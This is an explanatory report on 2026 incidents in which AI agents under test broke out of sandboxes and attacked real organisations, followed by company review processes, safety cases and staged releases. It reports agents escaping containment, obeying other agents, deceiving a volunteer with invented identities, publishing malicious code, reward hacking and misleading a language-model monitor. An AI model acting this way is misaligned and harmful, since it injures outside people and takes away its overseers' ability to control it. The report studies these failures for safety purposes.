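The main weakness of the replication is that the models were right that no outsiders existed, whereas a model that dismissed the risk to outsiders during the incidents was making a dangerous mistake. Anthropic points out that the replication's messages supposedly from people sounded as if a language model had written them, and one had. The results therefore give some idea of *hₛ*, the rate of harm when a model assumes a simulation, but not of *q*, the chance that it will wrongly assume one in live use.

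The rates may also be too high because the auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and nobody knows how often live users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. Comparing the rates between models is more informative than looking at each percentage alone, because all the models faced similar pressure. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and they did less harm when they reached that conclusion.

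Two other simulations had mixed results. In the first, a model could finish an ordinary programming or data task only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried most often, in 70% of runs, so the tendency predates Mythos 5.

Anthropic also simulated parts of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack (earn rewards by cheating on tasks) did in 38% of runs. Because the researchers know what they changed in this model, the comparison is better evidence about causes than the incidents are. It suggests that learning to cheat in training can make a model more likely to attack outside systems.

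Replaying the original transcripts with newer models avoids inventing a setting, because most of the content comes from the real internet. Mythos 5.1 usually held back at the points where the earlier models had gone ahead. Opus 5 always held back in Mythos 5's transcript, but only about half the time in Opus 4.7's and almost never in the research model's. Most replays covered only one turn, and the new model was continuing another model's run, so it might have acted differently in a run of its own.

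### Why might a model assume that it is in a simulation?

Models spend much of their training in simulations. A company that wants a model to practise booking tickets normally builds an imitation website, because a real one would charge for every attempt. If nearly all the websites a model uses in training are imitations, guessing that the next one is an imitation will usually be right in training but usually wrong in live use. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards assuming they were in a simulation whenever they were uncertain.

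A model can also learn that a simulation allows actions that would be wrong elsewhere. In one training task, Mythos 5 had access to a colleague's credit card but no card of its own. It recognised that using the colleague's card could be financial misuse, but went ahead because it was "a sandbox anyway". It was right about the sandbox, but this habit of reasoning would be dangerous outside one.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Researchers searched training episodes for cases where models justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying the setting was simulated. They found such reasoning in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in a group of faulty computer tasks. Within tasks of this kind, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so training did not appear to be reinforcing it. Opus 5 finished training at 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5, but did far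 less harm in the replication. The frequency of such reasoning in training is evidently not enough to predict a model's later behavior.

The evidence for a remedy is better. Anthropic trained some models on tasks that a real obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the models only for accepting this and stopping. In simulated scenarios graded from 1 (best) to 10, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had removed some early tasks of this kind from the released model's training, and now considers that a mistake.

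A useful habit for a model is to stay within the permitted scope even if everything looks simulated, and to stop if it can't do the task there. This is more useful than refusing every attack, because testers and defenders need models that can practise attacks in a sandbox. Teaching models to recognise real systems more accurately would also help, but a model that behaves well only when it is sure a system is real will still be unsafe when it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

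### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's incident also began with cybersecurity tests, and it showed that recognising a real target is not always enough. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company did not plan to release carried out most of the activity. Many agents working on separate tasks were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet. They got around these restrictions, shared information and entered Hugging Face's live systems, where they obtained some private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

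The tests gave the agents strong reasons to keep looking for other routes. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents had already found the required answer by cheating but thought the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Some therefore continued for days, trying to get a higher score that was not available.

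Unlike Mythos 5, at least some of these agents stated that their target was real. One wrote that it was attacking an outside organisation and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but added that it still had its goal. A second paused because it had not been asked to harm real systems, then continued when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. In the table's terms, these agents were in a real setting and treated it as real, but they disagreed about what to do.

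These tests lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's live products, including ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (its standing instructions), filters, and automated reviews of proposed actions. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how likely a model was to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. Using the production harness and system prompt could reduce that likelihood by a factor of more than 100.

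If a model compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs without the harness and instructions, for example, a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate to 0.1%. The reduction is strong evidence that tests of a bare model can overstate the danger of a finished product. But OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates or separate the effects of the harness and the instructions. The figure also comes from tests similar to those that had just gone wrong, so it may not apply to other dangers.

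The incident also suggests that a model could be more dangerous before release than after, because a company may use it internally for months without its production safeguards. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

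Staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. The people who led the response to a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Better monitoring would have helped only if its warnings had reached someone who would act on them.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May or the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network. Outsiders depend more heavily on OpenAI's account for those events.

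### What the companies changed

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let individual projects resume as it checked them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

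The pause had more than one cause. OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped part of its development over safety concerns.

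The new rules brought research environments closer to the standard of live ones. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and network controls that should still hold if someone compromises a single service. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

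Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a new classifier monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, outside testers have to check that their sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved.

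They also have to state the scope of the exercise as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear even if a misconfiguration opens a connection. If they write "You do not have internet access" instead, the open connection makes the statement false, and the model may decide that the connection is part of the simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

Experiments with Opus 4.7 support this change. When researchers replayed its run from points during the incident, it acted against the real company's system in about 69% of cases, counting those where it only read information. Adding a record that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, and those actions were mostly reading. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

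Still, the reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect after a few turns, so an instruction at the start of a long run may not be enough. Letting a model quit safely could also help. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without a penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Monitoring can also miss this behavior. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the incident transcripts, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor, which was also a language model. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's agents were easier to catch in this respect because some had written openly that they were attacking a real company.

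Anthropic's production safeguards would have done better. Its cyberattack filters would have blocked all three incidents it tested. A separate classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, because those actions looked much like a normal exercise.

Other organisations had similar problems. In early August, Meta disclosed that a testing company's misconfiguration had let a model in development enter an outside system (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing new models. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic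 disclosed that it had paused some of its own training.

### Why tests need different protection from live systems

A test without production safeguards needs something else to protect outsiders. Lu, writing in November 2026, compares the two settings:

| | During evaluation | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | New training may have produced unexpected abilities | Earlier tests provide evidence, but only for the conditions they covered |
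| Safety controls | Testers may relax some of them deliberately | All of them stay active |
| Main protection for outsiders | An outer boundary that holds even if controls inside it are off | Several layers that check permissions and block unsafe actions |
| Observation | The riskiest runs may need fuller records and a lower threshold for alerts | Staff can review records while the system keeps working |
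| Response to a failure | Testers may let it continue safely to see what happens next | Operators block or contain it, and may shut the system down |

The comparison shows why copying production safeguards into every test would not work. If a filter stops a model's first attempt at an attack, testers won't learn whether the attack would have succeeded or what the model would have tried next. They can let the attack continue only if something outside the sandbox will stop it from reaching anyone else.

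Lu proposes putting one boundary inside another, with a simulated outside world between them. A model that leaves the inner sandbox can interact with the simulated systems but cannot harm a real organisation. Monitors are also outside the sandbox, where the model can't change their records. The test stops if the outer boundary is at risk.

Someone also has to check that the outer boundary works. A separate program could try to reach the internet from inside the test and confirm from network records that the attempt failed. This is much easier than predicting what a capable model will do. Running the check from every machine the models could use would probably have revealed the open connections in Anthropic's tests. It would have helped OpenAI less, because its sandbox had passed its tests before the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in it.

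A model may recognise that the outside world in a test is simulated, which is the same problem as in Anthropic's replication. Such a test can safely show whether the model is able to leave its sandbox, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model would attack a company it knew to be real.

### How much realism is worth the risk?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had chosen to accept some of this risk. It gave models internet access in a cybersecurity exercise so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also had the developers' cyberattack filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in late July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test.

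Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

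AISI's sandbox was already open to the internet, so no agent broke out of it. The institute had judged this access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. A general security alert revealed the problem three days after the behaviour began.

The incident produced evidence that a sealed test might have missed. AISI had never before seen a model target real people with this kind of deception without specific prompting. But the evidence is not entirely clear. Even with real internet access, a model may not treat a test as real, and AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were acting on real people. Faulty instructions in some runs had also led the agents to think that the task had no permitted solution.

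Live access also places burdens on people outside the test that an evaluator's budget does not include. The volunteer had to deal with an attack that the institute was meant to be studying, and companies had to investigate intrusions by models they had never used. None of them had agreed to take part, and resetting the test environment could not undo the effects on them. These burdens would be hard to justify if a list of approved downloads would have met the same need.

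Evaluators can avoid much of the risk by using separate tests for different questions. They can measure how capable an attacker a model could be by removing its safeguards and sealing it in a simulated network, where it matters less whether the model recognises the simulation. They can study how it will behave in ordinary use by keeping the production safeguards and replaying realistic work with simulated tools. The most dangerous test combines open internet access, missing safeguards and a task that may be impossible, and it resembles few situations in ordinary use.

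Some tests will still need live internet access. Criminals use the real internet, and a simulated one may leave out a service that makes an attack much easier. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. Anthropic will consider live-internet tests of unreleased models case by case, depending on whether it and the outside testers can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the permitted scope.

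More realistic simulations make it harder for a model to tell when it has left the test. Cybersecurity exercises often include convincing company names, websites and staff, so a model can't safely assume that a convincing target is real. Testers can set clear limits on what the model may touch, repeat them during long runs and enforce them through the network. These limits don't depend on the model recognizing that it has left the test.

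## How do AI companies decide that a model may move to the next stage?

AI companies use stage reviews, in which people examine the evidence about a model and decide whether it may move to wider use, for example from a sandbox to the company's staff. The reviewers have to use judgement because tests of a frontier model always leave some failures unmeasured. At GOV.UK, by contrast, software can automatically move a new version from staging to production if the version passes its smoke tests.

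OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers evidence from fixed tests for known problems, monitoring of models during training and staff use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers search for misbehaviour. Reviewers also need to know what the model could help an attacker do and how well its safeguards work. They may then approve the move, refuse it or ask for more tests. They may also approve it with fewer users or permissions than the company had planned.

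### Capability thresholds and stage thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. A company might require extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Stage thresholds determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a model might have to pass certain tests before staff may use it on company code.

A model's capability and its stage can change separately. If a company takes a model out of its sandbox and gives it access to staff messages, the model is no more capable but can do more damage. If further training makes a sandboxed model better at hacking, its users and permissions stay the same, but the sandbox may no longer be strong enough. A company that sets only capability thresholds may therefore overlook the danger of new permissions, and one that reviews models only before release may overlook new abilities in a model still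 in training.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies commonly include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready, and timetables for testing during training, before deployment and afterwards. The details differ from company to company.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies mainly on capability thresholds. It covers severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

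| Ability | When a model counts as High | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | It gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | It removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Strong security, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
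| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security |

The cybersecurity rule covers staff use partly because a model that is good at hacking might get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for such a model, so it committed to halting further development until it had.

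A review under the framework has five steps:

1. Testers run automated tests on the model and compile a Capabilities Report. They use its most capable settings and a version that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker might get past the refusals.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study.
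3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and suggests improvements or narrower conditions of use.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision.

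The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which can reject its recommendation or decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

The standard leaves room for judgement. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable risk, so two reviewers could agree about every test result and still disagree about the decision. OpenAI also treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may later reveal more capability in the same model. A model that falls just below a threshold at its review could be above it a few months later without retraining.

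Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can use another. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. The last condition matters most, because OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a great deal and still meet the second. If a competitor's safeguards stopped half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 99%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Whether this added to the overall risk would depend on how many attackers could get the same help elsewhere, which is hard to measure.

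Thresholds can also be hard to apply when the evidence is incomplete. In August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The framework calls for additional safeguards even when a model is only forecast to reach Critical, so OpenAI had grounds to act without proof. It announced the training pause that month.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

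OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a system of stage reviews. The company also kept using its capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published a day earlier, includes tests for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

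OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment under new rules described in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Before each move, a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards.

| Move | What changes | What OpenAI requires first |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model leaves its sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, plus the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that public users get |
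| From staff use to release | The model gets many more users, tasks and settings, and some users try to make it cause harm | More tests of alignment and safety. For the most advanced models, OpenAI also runs automated attacks, publishes a system card, brings in outside testers and reviews the alerts from staff use |

Before staff can use a new model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays past coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down any intention to cheat in its reasoning. Once staff have access, those who use OpenAI's coding agent must normally also use an automatic reviewer, which refers risky actions back to them.

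During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. But staff can't use a model for real work unless it has access to real systems. After the first review, OpenAI therefore depends much more on the model behaving well, even though no customer has used it yet.

Companies also need a backup for when containment fails. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent doing a search task in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI only stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

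A model can also move back a stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods. A limited group of staff used it and encountered kinds of failure that had not appeared in earlier tests. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model's alignment and monitoring before restoring access. Pistillo and Stix recommended this kind of return from realistic use to closer testing. It worked here because only a small group had the model and OpenAI could easily withdraw it.

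A company may also decide not to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation, ideally to the standard of a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company would then have to justify continuing to train a model, as well as letting people use it.

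In a safety case, a company has to report how a model scored on tests and explain why those scores support the decision. For example, a company that wants to let staff use a new model on live code might argue that the model rarely attempts anything destructive, that a filter blocks most of these attempts, and that a monitor catches the rest in time for someone to undo them. Reviewers can then ask for evidence on each point and work out what would happen if one were wrong.

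They also have to check whether the protections fail together. If the model attempts a destructive action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the filter and the monitor each miss 10% of attempts, then about 1 task in 100,000 causes damage, provided the misses are independent. If the monitor misses the same attempts as the filter, the rate is 1 in 10,000 and the monitor adds no protection. The Mythos 5 incident shows how this can happen, because the reasoning the model used to justify its actions also misled the monitor reading it.

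A claim that a model can't escape its sandbox is much easier to support than a claim that it will behave well in situations nobody has tried. To test whether a model can escape, OpenAI suggests first giving it a simpler version of the security controls with easier weaknesses. If the model can't exploit those, reviewers have better grounds for trusting the real controls.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A safety case may also leave out a route to harm. Before the hacking incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs of realism and no permitted solution, so a well-argued safety case for those tests could still have missed the problem.

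### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Early results in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be much more capable than Anthropic's previous models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before staff began using an early version widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February 2026.

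The review had a narrower scope than a release review would, but a day is short even for that. Suppose the testers ran 3,000 independent tasks in a day and found no failures. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean up to 20 failures a day if staff gave the model 20,000 tasks a day. Some tasks also take longer than a day to run. The runs in Anthropic's four hacking incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

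Anthropic found further problems after its staff began using the model. The system card it published six weeks later described problematic actions by early internal versions and weaknesses in Anthropic's own safety processes. Anthropic still considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. In the expected harm formula, the failure rate had fallen but the possible harm per failure had risen.

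In testing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, mainly organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, did not require this restriction. Under that policy, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, although it was less confident about the model's ability to speed up AI research than it had been for any earlier model.

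Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its written policy required. But the same freedom to use judgement can lead a company to accept a risk, as happened with Mythos 5.

### The choice between two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with impossible tasks that teach a model to stop and one without them. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version and now considers that a mistake. Its account of the decision lets readers compare what the company knew then with what it found out afterwards.

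| Question | Evidence at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the impossible tasks improve alignment? | Very little evidence either way | A version of the model with more training of this kind showed less biased reasoning than the released one |
| Did they have side effects? | Weak evidence that they made the model lazier | Anthropic no longer thinks they were particularly to blame |
| Was the version without them less aligned? | Slightly, but by no more than models normally vary from one training run to another | Removing the tasks probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with newer models |
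| Which version was more useful? | Staff found the one without them much more usable, and Anthropic expected customers to agree | Anthropic has not revised this judgement |

There was no clear warning against this choice. Both versions misbehaved in similar ways, at slightly different rates, and the released one scored about as well overall as Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also unsure about the quality of the early versions of the impossible tasks used in the testing.

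People notice a difference in usability much more easily than a difference in alignment. Staff can tell within days that a model asks too many questions. But suppose one version does something harmful in 1% of tests and the other in 1.5%. Testers would need about 7,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Even then, they could not tell whether the training tasks had caused the difference or whether it came from chance variation between training runs. To find out, they would have to train each version several times, which is expensive for a frontier model.

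When the evidence on alignment is this weak, the decision depends on what the company does by default. Anthropic dropped a safety measure because it could not show that the measure helped. If its rule had been to keep safety measures until there was good evidence against them, the same results would have led it to keep this one. Accepting any decline within normal variation is also risky if a company does it repeatedly, because ten versions could each be a little worse than the last without any single review finding a clear change.

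Comparing a new model with an older one guards against this only if the tests measure the relevant behavior. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview had appeared comparable in Anthropic's earlier tests, but Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning when it made the decision. It later built a test for biased reasoning, with 12 scenarios run five times each. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos Preview about 2.4, where a lower score is better. The new test may exaggerate the gap, since the researchers chose scenarios that had already led Mythos 5 and other models into biased reasoning.

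It is also uncertain how much the choice contributed to the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The better-scoring model in Anthropic's later experiment was a new branch with a broader set of these tasks, not the version the company had rejected, so nobody knows what that version would have done in the same exercise. Because the chosen and rejected versions differed in their rewards as well as their tasks, the staff's preference could have come largely from the penalty for needless questions. Anthropic might have been able to keep the impossible tasks and still produce a model that people liked.

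Anthropic says it will not accept this kind of compromise as it trains more powerful models. It has also added impossible tasks to its pre-release tests, and is adapting those tests to cover runs of thousands of steps and several agents working together.

### Can companies judge their own models?

The Mythos 5 decision shows how commercial pressure can affect a review even when everyone involved is honest, because the company needs a product that customers want to use. Safety work also takes money and time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that OpenAI's extra monitoring will reduce profit margins and that customers will wait longer for new agents. A competitor that does less of this work can release its models sooner and more cheaply.

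Companies do sometimes hold models back despite such drawbacks. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most of its customers. These cases show that a review can end in a refusal, but not that companies refuse often enough. Outsiders hear about announced refusals but seldom learn how close reviewers came to rejecting a model they approved. The delay from a refusal can also be short. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

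Short test periods are a related worry. The Decoder noted that the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI argues in the framework that it now releases models more often and therefore needs automated tests that keep up, along with occasional deeper investigations. This is reasonable for a small update to a well-understood model, where most of the earlier evidence still applies, but less convincing for a model like Mythos Preview, whose abilities improved more than usual. Automated tests can cover many more tasks in a day, but they can't reproduce several weeks of a model working with the same people and systems.

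The people who judge a model work for the company that wants to use it, and this is the hardest objection to answer. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and makes the final decision. As internal checks, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or propose that the company publish an incident, and the board can reverse a decision. But all of these people see the evidence that the company has chosen to collect, and outsiders see even less of it.

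In November 2026 OpenAI began to let outsiders examine more of this evidence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

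Anthropic has given METR similar access for its investigation of the hacking incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Embedded assessors might not have prevented the choice of the worse version of Mythos 5, because they would have seen the same noisy results and no existing test had revealed the problem. But they would have had no product to sell, so they might have asked for stronger evidence before the company dropped a safety measure. They could also have reported publicly that staff preference had decided the matter, instead of leaving Anthropic to disclose this after an incident.

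How much assessors can find out depends on what the company lets them examine. METR and Redwood Research, for example, examined only one week of the Hugging Face incident. Timing also matters. METR's investigation at Anthropic began after the models had caused harm, whereas an assessor inside a company can examine the evidence during a stage review. An assessor who thinks a model is not ready still has to persuade the company's leaders or board, or publish the disagreement.

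## How is a release staged, watched and reversed?

Once reviewers approve a model for wider use, the company has to decide who gets it first and how quickly. It can run the model on live inputs without using the output, give it to a small share of users, compare it with the old version in a trial, or restrict access to people it has chosen. All four methods limit the harm from faults that the tests missed, but they detect different faults and put different people at risk.

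| Method | Who receives the new version's output | What it can detect | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Only the people running the test | Wrong outputs and technical faults on live inputs | Hardly anyone, though the testers handle real people's data |
| Canary release | A small share of users | Frequent faults that somebody or some software notices | Those users, who usually have not volunteered |
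| Comparison trial | Some users, while others keep the old version | Differences in whatever the company measures, such as ratings | Whichever group gets the worse version |
| Access for chosen users | People or organisations the company selects | Faults and uses that appear in real work | Those users, and outsiders if access leaks |

If something goes wrong, the company can attempt a rollback, which means withdrawing the new version and restoring the earlier one. This doesn't undo what people have already done with the new version's output.

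### Shadow deployment

Hospitals call shadow deployment a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On images held back from its development data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

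From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing the predictions to their doctors. The score fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked, including the 387 that were not.

The new patients were younger on average, and the mix of left and right kidneys differed. Adjusting for both raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The development images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of data, the model scored 0.91 on another 202 patients. It caught 97% of blockages but still wrongly flagged almost half of the unblocked kidneys.

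The silent trial showed, without changing anyone's treatment, that the first version would have pointed the doctors towards surgery for every infant. A British evaluation of a chest X-ray system, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, also began with a silent trial, and the hospital used the results to prepare its safety case. But hospitals have no standard method for such trials, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

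Shadow deployment can't show how people will respond to the outputs, because nobody acts on them. For example, it would not have revealed whether doctors trusted the model too much. OpenAI's simulations with old conversations had the same limitation.

Agents are as hard to run in shadow as they are to simulate. A shadow agent's actions can't take effect while it stays in shadow, so the rest of its run is unrealistic. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a similar problem in ordinary software. If the live and shadow versions share a cache (a store of recent results), each can reuse results the other has fetched, which makes the shadow version look faster than it is.

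### Canary release

A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users first, so that engineers can find faults before everyone has it. They compare this group with the remaining users, called the control group, over the same period. Comparing the new version's results with the old version's from the previous week is riskier, because people may use a service differently at the weekend or during a busy month.

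Engineers also have to measure the two versions separately. In Google's example, a faulty new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point. That could easily look like ordinary variation. When engineers plot each version's error rate, the fault is obvious, and software can withdraw the new version automatically.

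Suppose an AI assistant gets 10 million uses a day and the company sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to a new version. If the new version has a fault that occurs once in 20,000 uses, the calculation for the first day is:

1. Expected failures: 100,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5
2. Chance of at least one failure: 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Rarer faults are much less likely to appear:

| How often the fault occurs | Expected failures on the canary's first day | Chance of at least one | Failures a day after full release |
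|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 uses | 5 | 99% | 500 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

For a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault even once, the company would have to run the canary for about 30 days.

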